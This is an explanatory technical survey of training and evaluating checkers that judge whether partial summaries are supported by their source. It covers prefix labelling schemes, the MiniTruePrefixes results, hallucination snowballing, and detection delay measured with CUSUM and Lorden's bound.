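Most of the natural errors in the training data come from a collection of model-written news summaries. For *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) trained five summarizers of different sizes and ran them on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A much larger model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. It labelled 475,563 of the roughly 1.4 million summaries inconsistent, including 68% of those from the smallest summarizer and 14% of those from the largest.

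These labels apply to whole summaries. To locate the errors, Harary and colleagues gave GPT-4 each unfaithful summary with its article and asked it to tag the first word, phrase or clause that the article contradicts or doesn't clearly support. They then used the span procedure to produce the prefix labels.

Experts checked 100 of the TrueTeacher labels, 50 "consistent" and 50 "inconsistent", and agreed with 89. They confirmed 49 of the "inconsistent" labels but only 40 of the "consistent" ones. A missed error does more harm in prefix training, because every prefix of a summary labelled "consistent" counts as supported, including those that contain the error.

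Harary and colleagues trained a first version of their checker on this data and examined its mistakes on a part of RAGTruthPrefixes that they had set aside for development. It often missed subtle errors, so they had an OpenAI model write short summaries that each contained one. They used four prompts, each for a different kind of error (the Halden examples are invented):

- **An unstated inference:** "The signal was overdue for repair."
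- **A wrong minor detail, such as a date or count:** "Five passengers were injured."
- **An emotional or symbolic interpretation:** "The collision shook confidence in the railway."
- **Several facts merged into a false generalization:** "Everyone on both trains was injured."

The model tagged each error as it wrote, so no one had to find the errors afterwards. Adding these summaries raised the checker's F1 by 2.9 points on RAGTruthPrefixes and 0.6 on SummEditsPrefixes. The larger gain on RAGTruthPrefixes is unsurprising, since its development examples had guided the choice of errors.

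Planted errors have had mixed results as training data. Gekhman and colleagues examined several earlier methods that altered existing text to plant errors, and found that the altered text was often not false. In one summary about a fire engine stuck in a sinkhole, changing "morning" to "night" created an error, but three other replacements did not.

They also tested whether wrong labels or unnatural text did more harm. They measured how often a trained checker scores a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one. This was 80.8% for a checker trained on human summaries with planted errors, and 85.3% after FLAN-PaLM relabelled those summaries. Model-written summaries gave 85.5% with labels deliberately corrupted to be about as inaccurate as the original ones, and 86.4% with FLAN-PaLM's labels. Natural text and accurate labels therefore helped about equally. The synthetic summaries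 that Harary and colleagues added are all model-written, but the mistakes a model makes when told to may differ from those it makes by accident.

### Three older labelling schemes

Earlier methods for steering generators labelled prefixes differently. Take the summary "Two trains collided near Halden on Tuesday, injuring four passengers". It has ten tokens if we count each word as one and ignore the comma. The collision was on Monday, so the error is at token seven, "Tuesday". The first six prefixes are supported and the last four are not.

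Choi and colleagues compare three schemes, which they attribute to FUDGE, NADO and their own method, RIPA (Reward Inflection Point Approximation):

| Scheme | Labels per summary | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE: cut at a random token, keep the final label | 1 | 0.6 |
| NADO: give every token the final label | 10 | 6 |
| RIPA: switch the label at the first error | 10 | 0 |

The finished summary is unfaithful, so FUDGE and NADO use that label even for prefixes that end before "Tuesday". Random cutting mislabels the same proportion of prefixes as labelling at every token, but each cut yields only one example. FUDGE may not usually use random cutting, however. Yang and Klein describe it for their couplet experiment, but in their general account FUDGE trains on every prefix with the final label, as NADO does.

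These labels are wrong only if the checker is meant to test support. For estimating the prefix value, they are correct on average. Suppose the generator, having written "Two trains collided near Halden on", finishes faithfully 80% of the time. Among many summaries sampled from that point, 80% will carry the label "faithful" and 20% "unfaithful". Meng and colleagues train their model with cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities. If the true value is $v$ and the model predicts $r$, the average error is

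$$-v \log r - (1 - v)\log(1 - r)$$

which is smallest when $r = v$, here 0.8. The apparently wrong labels carry the information that one continuation in five goes wrong. This works only if the summaries come from the generator that the model will steer, and so Meng and colleagues sample their training data from it.

RIPA's labels suit a test of support, but they require knowing where each error starts. Choi and colleagues considered human marking too difficult to obtain and created the errors artificially. They cut a summary at a random point and had a language model continue it at a temperature of 1.4, then labelled every token of the continuation unfaithful. (Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a value above 1 makes improbable words more likely.)

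The label therefore switches where the new text begins, whether or not an error begins there. If the model had taken over after "near" in the example, "Halden" and "on" would both have the wrong label. If it had written a faithful ending, every label in that ending would be wrong. An automatic evaluator's average consistency score fell from 0.88 for the original summaries to 0.36 for the altered ones, which suggests that most of the continuations contained errors. But 32% of the sampled tokens were outside the generator's 50 most probable, so the checker also trained on words that the decoder, which is limited to those 50, would never select.

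### Errors that are hard to place

All of these schemes depend on an error having a location in the summary. One summary in the RAGTruthPrefixes development data read, in simplified form, "Three women were charged with attempting to join ISIS". According to the article, police had arrested three women on terror charges, but only one faced that charge. The error lies in combining the correct number of arrests with the charge against one woman.

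An annotator could reasonably mark either "Three women" or "attempting to join ISIS" as the unsupported span. If the annotator marks "Three women", the procedure labels every prefix that reaches "women" as unsupported. At least four of those labels are wrong, because "Three women were charged with" can still continue "terror offences". If the annotator marks "attempting to join ISIS", the procedure labels only the full sentence as unsupported, and even that label is debatable because the sentence could continue "or planning a bomb attack".

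Annotators often disagree about span boundaries. In RAGTruth, the two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses but only 78.8% on spans. The discard rule limits how much these disagreements affect prefix labels. If one annotator marks "Tuesday" and another marks "on Tuesday", the prefix ending at "on" is supported under the first marking and discarded under the second, so the two markings don't give it opposite labels. That could happen only if the prefix ended before one span started and at or after the end of the other, which requires spans that don't overlap, such as "Three women" and "attempting to join ISIS".

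In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) propose QASemConsistency, a different way to locate errors. A parser splits the summary into short question-answer pairs, each linking one event to one participant or detail, and annotators judge whether the source supports each pair. One example is a summary about "a man who died of measles", written from an article that does not establish the cause of death. The pair "Who died? A man" is supported, but "How someone died? from measles" is not. In their data, 27% of events had both supported and unsupported pairs.

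Cattan and colleagues collected judgements on 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and search-engine answers. Agreement ranged from 0.67 to nearly 0.8 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends the agreement scale to several annotators. The news summaries came from an earlier dataset, CLIFF, whose annotators had marked individual tokens and reached only 0.35. In ten of the 74 summaries, CLIFF's annotators had marked no errors, but the new annotators judged at least one pair unsupported. Cattan and colleagues reviewed these ten and found real errors in seven and a mistake by their own annotators in one. The other two could be read either way.

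In the ISIS example, the pair "Who attempted to join something? Three women" would capture the error without marking any single phrase as wrong. The pairs about the charge might miss it. "Who was charged? Three women" and "What was someone charged with? Attempting to join ISIS" are both true if judged separately, because "someone" can refer to the one woman who faced that charge. Splitting a sentence into pairs can thus hide an error in how its parts combine, unless another pair exposes it or the annotator keeps the whole sentence in mind.

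The pairs would still need to be converted into prefix labels. One possible rule, which Cattan and colleagues don't propose, is to label a prefix unsupported once it contains both halves of an unsupported pair. In "Four trains collided near Halden", the unsupported pair is "What collided? Four trains", so the label would change at "collided". That is one word late, since "Four trains" already can't be continued into a supported sentence, but it avoids labelling "Four" unsupported.

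Such labels would be laborious to produce by hand, since a sentence has 6.3 pairs on average, and unreliable if produced automatically. The parser's F1 is about 76% for verbs and 72% for nouns that describe events. Of the models that Cattan and colleagues tested as judges of the pairs, GPT-4o was the most accurate, with 75.7% balanced accuracy on the news summaries.

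## Training a checker on partial text and testing it

Harary and colleagues used these labels to train a checker, MiniTruePrefixes. It is a version of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model with about 1.2 billion parameters. Its input is the source, introduced by "Premise", followed by the prefix, introduced by "Hypothesis". The model learned to write "1" if the source supports the prefix and "0" if it doesn't. The checker's score is the probability of "1", and a prefix passes if that score is above 0.5.

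A one-token verdict is faster than a longer one and can be as accurate. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, studied a checker that normally lists every unsupported passage in a finished answer. Near the start of its output, the checker closes the list if it found nothing and otherwise begins the first entry. They supplied the fixed opening of the list and had the checker write only the next token. On 2,015 responses from coding agents, this took 85% less time than writing the complete lists and gave an F1 of 83.43, compared with 83.41 for the lists.

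### Why a left-to-right model suits growing text

Llama processes text from left to right, so its internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding a token to the summary doesn't change the earlier states. The program can therefore store the parts of those states needed for later tokens, known as keys and values, and compute only the new token's state.

Suppose the source has 500 tokens and the summary has 60. Checking every prefix from scratch means processing 501 tokens, then 502, and so on up to 560, for a total of 31,830. With stored states, the total is 560. If the prompt has fixed text after the prefix, the model must process that text again for each check, but it is usually only a few tokens. The saving depends on putting the source first, because if the prefix came first, every new token would change the states of the whole source.

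Many older checkers, including the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck that Harary and colleagues use for comparison, read text in both directions. A new word can therefore change the model's representation of every other word, so the program has to reprocess the source and the prefix at each step.

Reading in one direction also stops later words from affecting how earlier ones are judged. *Answering While You Type* (2026) describes a procedure where a language model checks a draft by the probability it gives to each token. A left-to-right model can check a whole draft in a single pass, because it judges each token using only the text before it. The procedure failed with two diffusion models, which read the whole draft at once and so could already see the tokens they were supposed to be judging. One of them, Dream-7B, accepted all 96 tokens of an account of the Byzantine Empire as the answer to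 a Python exercise, with a median probability of 0.999.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, Harary and colleagues trained the Llama model on whole summaries from TrueTeacher and on ANLI, an NLI dataset of deliberately difficult examples. They call the result MiniTrue. On five datasets of finished summaries, it ranked a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one 85.3% of the time on average. The original TrueTeacher checker, which has 11 billion parameters, did so 87.8% of the time.

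Ordinary NLI training prepares models poorly for fragments. Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues (2023) point out that, on the usual notion of logical inference, nothing follows from a question, a command or an incomprehensible piece of a sentence. They found that neither MNLI, probably the most important NLI dataset, nor the models trained on it reflect this.

In the second stage, Harary and colleagues trained MiniTrue further on prefixes to produce MiniTruePrefixes. They used a learning rate 40 times lower than before and changed only the last layer, to preserve what MiniTrue had learned about entailment. Retraining every layer gave worse results. The two checkers therefore have identical earlier layers, but their scores on partial text differ widely. This suggests that MiniTrue already computed much of the information needed to judge a prefix but that its last layer had not learned to use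 it.

### Results on the two test sets

The scores below are F1 for unsupported prefixes, multiplied by 100. The first row is calculated from the share of unsupported prefixes in each set, and the other rows are published results.

| Checker | SummEditsPrefixes | RAGTruthPrefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every prefix | 66.7 | 14.4 |
| MiniTrue | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| MiniCheck | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 |

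MiniTrue and MiniCheck do only slightly better on SummEditsPrefixes than a program that flags everything. MiniTruePrefixes scores highest on both SummEditsPrefixes and RAGTruthPrefixes, and most of its advantage over MiniTrue came from the natural errors in its training data. Before Harary and colleagues added the planted errors, MiniTruePrefixes scored 77.5 on the first set and 44.7 on the second.

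The published 95% confidence intervals for MiniTruePrefixes are ±1.0 on SummEditsPrefixes and ±0.6 on RAGTruthPrefixes, about what they would be if every prefix were an independent example. If prefixes from the same document have a correlation of 0.05, as assumed earlier, the intervals would widen to about ±4.3 and ±2.2. The 14-point lead over MiniCheck on RAGTruthPrefixes would still be clear, but the 5-point lead on SummEditsPrefixes would be much less certain.

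### How the share of unsupported prefixes affects F1

Half the prefixes in SummEditsPrefixes are unsupported, versus about 8% in RAGTruthPrefixes. F1 scores on the two datasets are therefore hard to compare, because F1 depends on precision, and precision falls when errors are rare.

A table of right and wrong verdicts makes the effect visible, and we can reconstruct one for RAGTruthPrefixes. Harary and colleagues also report an F1 of 95.0 for the supported class. If $c$ is the number of correct verdicts on one class and $E$ is the total number of mistakes (missed errors plus false alarms), then

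$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + E} \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{F_1}{2(1 - F_1)}\,E$$

For unsupported prefixes, with an F1 of 0.476, $c$ is 0.454$E$. For supported ones, with 0.950, it is 9.5$E$. These two numbers and $E$ itself must add up to the 210,678 prefixes in the set, so $E$ is about 19,200. The four groups are then approximately:

| | Unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8,700 | 11,600 |
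| No alarm | 7,700 | 182,700 |

The checker flags 53% of the unsupported prefixes and 6% of the supported ones. Because there are almost 12 supported prefixes for every unsupported one, more than half of the prefixes it flags are supported.

The same calculation for the other checkers gives these rates:

| Test set and checker | Unsupported prefixes caught | Supported prefixes flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
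|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEditsPrefixes: MiniTrue | 58% | 8% | 88% | 75% |
| SummEditsPrefixes: MiniCheck | 67% | 17% | 80% | 75% |
| SummEditsPrefixes: MiniTruePrefixes | 72% | 12% | 86% | 80% |
| RAGTruthPrefixes: MiniTrue | 39% | 12% | 21% | 63% |
| RAGTruthPrefixes: MiniCheck | 57% | 16% | 23% | 71% |
| RAGTruthPrefixes: MiniTruePrefixes | 53% | 6% | 43% | 74% |

On RAGTruthPrefixes, MiniCheck catches slightly more errors than MiniTruePrefixes but raises 2.6 times as many false alarms, which is entirely why its F1 is 14 points lower. The gap is only 3 points in balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on how common errors are.

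The comparison may also slightly favor MiniTruePrefixes. Harary and colleagues chose the version of their model with the best F1 on development data, some of which came from RAGTruthPrefixes. If MiniCheck flagged errors only at lower entailment scores, it would catch fewer errors but raise fewer false alarms, and its F1 might well improve.

F1 drops from 78.1 to 47.6 mostly because errors are rare in RAGTruthPrefixes. If MiniTruePrefixes caught 72% of unsupported prefixes there and flagged 12% of supported ones, as it does on SummEditsPrefixes, it would raise about 11,800 correct alarms and 23,200 false ones, for a precision of 34% and an F1 of about 46. RAGTruthPrefixes is also somewhat harder, as the difference in balanced accuracy shows, but that difference is far smaller than 30 points.

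Modern generators make fewer mistakes than those used for RAGTruth, so errors may be even rarer in practice. If 2% of prefixes were unsupported and the checker kept its detection and false-alarm rates from RAGTruthPrefixes, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. A balanced test set can't show this. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) similarly warns that its own balanced sample of RAGTruth measures how well a detector ranks sentences, but not how common errors are.

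### Short prefixes

Harary and colleagues also grouped prefixes by how much of their sentence they covered. In the shortest group, which covers up to 32% of the sentence, MiniTruePrefixes had an F1 of 27.0 and MiniTrue had 4.9. MiniTruePrefixes scored higher than MiniTrue in every group, including complete sentences, and its scores were higher for longer prefixes.

Its low score on short prefixes could also be due to rarity. Under the labelling rule, an error counts in this group only if it begins and ends in the first third of its sentence. In a 30-token sentence, that is ten tokens, less than the average marked span, so most errors in this group must be short, such as a wrong name or number.

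If both models judged these short prefixes as well as they judge prefixes in general, no single share of unsupported prefixes would explain both scores. A share of 2.4% would explain MiniTruePrefixes' score of 27, but MiniTrue would then score about 12, not 4.9. A share of 0.8% would explain MiniTrue's score, but MiniTruePrefixes should then score about 12 as well. Training on prefixes must therefore have helped more at the start of a sentence than it did overall.

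### Sixty mistakes

Harary and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of the 60 mistakes mentioned earlier, all on RAGTruthPrefixes. In their tables, "entailed" is the positive verdict, so a false positive is a missed error and a false negative is a false alarm.

| Main cause | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix too short or ambiguous | 1 (3.3%) | 4 (13.3%) |
| Misled by surface wording | 10 (33.3%) | 4 (13.3%) |
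| Support requires an inference | none | 13 (43.3%) |
| Depends on world knowledge | 1 (3.3%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Clear case, plainly misjudged | 16 (53.3%) | 6 (20.0%) |
| Wrong label in the test set | 2 (6.7%) | 2 (6.7%) |

The checker can err in either direction if it relies on shared vocabulary. It would approve "Four passengers were killed" because all those words appear in the Halden report, and it might reject a faithful paraphrase that shares few words with the source. The largest group of false alarms involves statements that the source supports only indirectly, such as "All four casualties survived", which follows from the report that four passengers were injured and none was killed.

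Harary and colleagues conclude that incompleteness is not a dominant cause of error. Scaling the two percentages up to all the checker's mistakes on RAGTruthPrefixes gives an estimate that incompleteness causes about 9% of them. However, the sample is small. One case in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%, and four in 30 with a rate of 4% to 31%.

The figure for missed errors is almost bound to be low, because the test set leaves out prefixes that stop partway through an error. The false alarms are better evidence, since a supported prefix can stop anywhere. The analysis doesn't separate short prefixes from long ones, so it can't show whether incompleteness matters more near the start of a sentence.

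The categories also measure whether a person would have enough context to decide, not whether the missing words made the task harder for the model. A prefix may be clear to a reader and still confuse a checker trained mainly on complete sentences. That mistake would be classed as a clear case that the checker misjudged, the most common cause of missed errors. A more direct test would complete each misjudged prefix without changing whether it is supported, then measure how often the checker gets the completed version right.

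The evidence so far suggests that prefixes rarely contain too little information for a verdict. But MiniTrue's result on short prefixes shows that these can still be hard for a model trained only on finished text to judge.

### The "US Army veteran" case

Harary and colleagues illustrate the benefit of prefix training with an article about John T. Booker Jr., who was arrested in a van containing what he thought was a bomb. Booker had enlisted in the US Army, but the Army ended his enlistment on March 24, 2014, two weeks before he was due to leave for basic training. MiniTruePrefixes rejected the partial summary "A US Army veteran has been arrested", while MiniTrue and MiniCheck both approved it.

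The summary is supported up to "A US Army", because it could continue "recruit whose enlistment was terminated has been arrested". It loses support at "veteran", since Booker never served. Much of the source still seems to match the summary, including the Army, Booker's enlistment and his arrest. To find the error, a checker has to use the fact that the enlistment ended two weeks before training was due to start, and infer that someone who never began training isn't a veteran.

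Harary and colleagues suggest that the other two checkers may have failed because they were trained only on full sentences. This example only weakly supports that explanation, because the prefix is a complete sentence except for the missing full stop. The content of the training data may matter more. MiniTruePrefixes was trained on summaries with four kinds of planted errors, one of which was a plausible inference that the source doesn't state, the same mistake as in this example.

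MiniTruePrefixes' lead over MiniTrue on complete sentences also suggests that some of its improvement is unrelated to handling incomplete text. Training MiniTrue on the same additional summaries, without cutting them into prefixes, could show how much. Any remaining advantage for MiniTruePrefixes would then come from training on partial text.

### Other checkers for partial text

Several systems from 2026 judge unfinished text, mostly at natural boundaries. Harary and colleagues suggest that the ends of meaningful units might be more reliable places to check than arbitrary tokens. *SAFE* (2026) checks each reasoning step in answers that combine facts from several passages. Its generator proposes a step, and a verifier compares it with the passages before the generator continues. If the step is invalid, the verifier also returns a diagnosis and advice on how to fix it.

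Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to harmful content in *SentGuard*. They argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, so their moderator runs at the end of each sentence. As with MiniTruePrefixes, training has two stages. The first uses complete conversations, and the second adds partial ones. The second stage keeps the complete conversations so that the model doesn't lose its ability to judge complete text. Harary and colleagues froze most of their model for the same reason. Yu and colleagues also add a third label, "uncertain", which can trigger further monitoring or early intervention. MiniTruePrefixes has only two labels, so only its score can indicate doubt.

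Their results give only mixed support to the claim that token-level checks are unstable. They compared SentGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a moderator that works token by token, by measuring how often each flagged a safe response at any point:

| Benchmark | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.5% | 4.0% |

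The token-level system had fewer false alarms on two of the four benchmarks and almost the same number on a third. The two moderators also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting for a sentence to end.

MiniTruePrefixes wrongly flags 6% of supported prefixes, but we can't work out from that rate how many faithful sentences it would interrupt. A faithful sentence of 20 tokens would get about one false alarm if the alarms were spread evenly, but most sentences would get none if the alarms came in long runs. For summaries, it would be useful to measure the share of faithful sentences interrupted.

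A detector trained only on complete text can sometimes do almost as well on partial text, but this depends on what it predicts. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector trained on questions with complete answers and then applied to answers in progress. Its AUROC, the ranking measure reported above for MiniTrue, was only 4.9 points lower with the first 5% of an answer's tokens than with all of them. However, the detector can also use the question, which may already indicate whether the generator is likely to answer correctly. Predicting a wrong answer this way is closer to estimating a prefix value than to finding an unsupported word.

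Harary and colleagues also propose using prefix scores to train generators, by rewarding or penalizing individual tokens. *BALTO* (2026) assigns token-level rewards without a prefix checker. A language model extracts factual claims from each finished response and verifies them, and the system then maps the verdicts onto the tokens that express each claim. A token that belongs to both a faithful claim and a hallucinated one counts as hallucinated. This works in training because the generator can finish its response before receiving any reward, but a checker that has to stop an error from reaching the reader can't wait that long.

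## Why an error should be caught early, and how late it is caught

An error is easiest to fix at the word where it begins, because the generator can still choose another word. In an example from Harary and colleagues, a summary begins "Former goalkeeper", and the generator's candidates for the next word include "Jeremy", "Roy" and "Nicky". The generator ranks "Jeremy" highest, though the source doesn't support it, but penalizing that name makes it write "Nicky", which is correct. In the Halden example, "injured" still has a probability of 0.5 when the generator is about to write "killed", but once "killed" is written, the error can only be fixed by deleting something.

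In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) tested how hard it is for a model to recover from a hallucination. The experiment ran a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, many times on each of 61 prompts. For 27 of them, the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes hallucinated, and the two kinds of answer diverged at the first token. Akarlar then copied internal activations from one run into another. Activations from a hallucinated run corrupted a correct one in 87.5% of trials, but activations from a correct run repaired a hallucinated one in only 33.3%. In a control with random activations, the figure was 12.5%. The experiment was small, used only one model and didn't involve summaries, but it suggests that a model can be pushed into an error more easily than it can be brought out of one.

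### Whether one error leads to more

A second reason to catch an error early is that later text builds on it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9677 is prime, to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models nearly always answered in their first token and explained afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 isn't prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, but when asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false explanations as wrong when shown them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models evidently wrote many of these statements to fit their first word, although they had the knowledge to reject them.

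Those models are now old, and the researchers chose questions where a wrong first word would force a false explanation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a more controlled test. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. They then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but models that reason before they answer were not. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, this is good evidence that errors cause further errors, at least in this task.

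In more recent work on long factual answers, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. The first group was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Part of the increase in this ratio arises because the small model's error rate after a supported claim was already 74%, which left little room for it to rise, compared with 29% in the larger model. But the absolute difference also grew, from about 6 percentage points to about 21.

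Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both kinds of claim, so that difficult topics wouldn't distort the comparison. But some parts of a topic are harder than others, so errors could still cluster without causing one another.

The study excludes summarization, and the evidence for this pattern is weaker in text based on a source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) looked for it in its own benchmark for detecting unfaithful text, and found that one unfaithful sentence did little to predict whether the next would be unfaithful. However, *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that long summaries get less faithful towards the end. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, the average faithfulness score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Scores for human-written summaries dipped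 in the middle but recovered.

Yang and colleagues link the decline to attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In most of the models they tested, attention moved from the source to the summary's own text as the summary grew. Mistral 7B showed neither this shift nor a consistent decline. This is a correlation across a few models, and the shift could reduce faithfulness even if the earlier text contained no errors.

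The case for snowballing in summaries is strongest within a sentence. A generator that has written "Four passengers were killed" will probably write when or how next. It is unclear whether it is then more likely to make a mistake about the signal two sentences later.

### Readers, computing costs and training

Many applications display each token as soon as the generator writes it, so a reader may see "Four passengers were killed" before the checker flags the error. The program could instead hold back each sentence until a checker has approved it. The reader would wait slightly longer, and a sentence-level checker would be enough. If the words must appear immediately, a checker that runs even one token late can't keep "killed" off the screen, though flagging the error quickly still limits how much false text follows.

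Stopping early also saves computation, but not much. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a detector that reads a generator's internal activations and saves an average of 18.4 tokens per hallucinated answer. If 30% of summaries contain an error, as in RAGTruth, the same saving would average about 5.5 tokens per summary, or under 5% of a 120-token summary. A separate checker with an eighth as many parameters as the generator would use more computation than this saves, since computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The generator would also have to replace the discarded text.

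In training, the problem is identifying which token caused the error. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a summarizer by rewarding it for summaries that an NLI model judged consistent with the source. Harary and colleagues point out that every token except the one that ends the summary received zero reward.

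Suppose the generator writes "Two trains collided near Halden and killed four passengers" and receives a low reward. The reward doesn't show that the error is in "killed" rather than "collided". The generator can learn the difference over many summaries, because "collided" also appears in faithful ones. A reward at the end can therefore work, but it gives less information per summary. Roit and colleagues caution that better consistency may make summaries less informative or closer to copies of the source.

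Token-level rewards would help here, but a system such as BALTO can assign them after the summary is finished. An alarm has to come quickly only if someone will act on it during generation, by steering the generator or stopping a live display.

### Measuring delay and false alarms

If an error begins at token $\theta$ and the checker raises an alarm at token $\tau$, the detection delay is $\tau - \theta$. When the error begins at "killed", an alarm on that word has a delay of 0, and an alarm on the next word has a delay of 1. If the checker never raises an alarm, $\tau$ is undefined, but leaving these misses out of the average would favor a checker that reacts only to obvious errors. Lu and colleagues, who measure delay in reasoning steps, therefore count a miss as a delay equal to the number of steps left in the chain.

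The delay also depends on where the annotator marked the start of the error. In the earlier "Pope of Argentina" example, the annotation starts two tokens before the summary loses support, so even a perfect test of support would be two tokens late.

A checker could achieve a delay of 0 by raising an alarm at every token, so delays are comparable only at the same rate of false alarms. One way to express that rate is the average number of faithful tokens between false alarms. An average of 100 corresponds to a rate of 1% per token, which sounds low. But if false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one in a faithful summary of 120 tokens is

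$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 0.70$$

so the checker would interrupt about 70% of faithful summaries. To interrupt only 1% of them, it could raise just one false alarm per 12,000 tokens or so. (The share would be lower if the alarms came in clusters.)

### A lower limit on the delay

The statistical theory of change detection deals with the same problem. The statistical properties of a stream of measurements change at an unknown moment, and the aim is to detect the change quickly without too many false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to the summarization, question-answering and data-description tasks in RAGTruth.

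Itkin first modelled the human labels as a Markov chain, in which the probability that a token is unsupported depends only on whether the previous token was. That probability is about 0.004 after a supported token and 0.907 after an unsupported one. Errors are therefore rare but tend to continue, lasting an average of 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens. Part of this persistence comes from annotators marking whole phrases. Giving the model a longer memory barely improved its fit.

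The model predicts the share of responses that contain an error reasonably well. With the unrounded onset probability of 0.0044, it predicts errors in about 41% of 120-token responses. In the test data, 943 of 2,700 responses (35%) contain one.

For each token, Itkin computed 33 measurements, including statistics about the text, scores from an NLI model and the generator's own probabilities. These measurements have one distribution before an error begins and another afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, $D$, is the average evidence that each token after the onset provides. Itkin estimated it at 3.5 nats, the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural ones. If $\gamma$ is the average number of tokens between false alarms, a theorem by Gary Lorden from 1971 gives

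$$\text{average delay} \geq \frac{\ln \gamma}{D} = \frac{\ln 100}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens}$$

To keep false alarms that rare, a detector must collect about $\ln \gamma$ nats of evidence before it reacts, and each token supplies $D$ nats on average. Stricter requirements raise the limit slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$. Allowing one false alarm per 12,000 tokens would give a limit of about 2.7.

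The figure of 1.3 is approximate. The theorem is exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, and it assumes that measurements at different tokens are independent. Some of Itkin's measurements cover several tokens, so each new token adds less information than the formula assumes, and the true limit is probably higher. A different method of estimating $D$ gave 2.8 nats and a limit of 1.6 tokens.

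### CUSUM: adding up the evidence

The method that reaches Lorden's limit as false alarms become rare is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954 and which is standard in quality control. At each token $t$, it calculates the evidence $e_t$ that an error has begun. This is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the measurements would be after an onset, divided by how probable they would be before one. CUSUM adds the evidence to a running sum, resets the sum to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. The sum after token $t$ is

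$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t)$$

Here is how it might work on the Halden summary, with invented evidence and a threshold of 3:

| Token | Evidence | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Four | −0.8 | 0 |
| passengers | −1.2 | 0 |
| were | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| killed | +2.1 | 2.4 |
| when | +1.4 | 3.8 |

The evidence of +2.1 at "killed" means the measurements there are about eight times as probable after an onset as before one. That isn't enough for an alarm, but the next word takes the sum past 3, so the delay is one token. Without the reset, the sum at "when" would be only 1.8, because the first two words would still count against an alarm. The reset discards evidence that the start of the summary is sound, because that evidence is of little use in judging whether an error has just begun.

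CUSUM requires both probability distributions to be known. When Itkin approximated them with simple bell curves, the delay was about 41 tokens. The alternative was to train a recurrent network and use its output as the evidence. Such a network reads the measurements in order and carries information from one token to the next.

### How late real detectors are

Itkin set each detector to raise one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, with these results:

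| Detector | Average delay when it caught the error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision-tree classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network reacted fastest, after 11 to 13 tokens, but it caught under a third of the errors. Itkin writes that every detector caught under a third, although the published results show that the decision trees caught 40%. The average error is about 11 tokens long, so even when the network catches one, the generator has typically finished writing the false phrase.

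Counting the tokens left in the response as the delay for each uncaught error raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Lorden's limit applies to an average over all errors, so this figure is fairer to compare with 1.3 than the 11 to 13 tokens for caught errors alone.

However, Itkin's method also counts an error as uncaught if the detector raised a false alarm before the error began. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, there is about a 40% chance of a false alarm in the first 50 tokens, so this probably accounts for many of the misses. The results support this explanation: when Itkin made the CUSUM detector stricter, from one false alarm per 50 tokens to one per 200, the share of errors it caught rose from 19% to 32%. A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms before the error begins, which here outweighed its normal tendency to catch fewer errors. When an early false alarm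 causes a miss, the reader sees a summary interrupted while it was still correct, rather than an undetected error.

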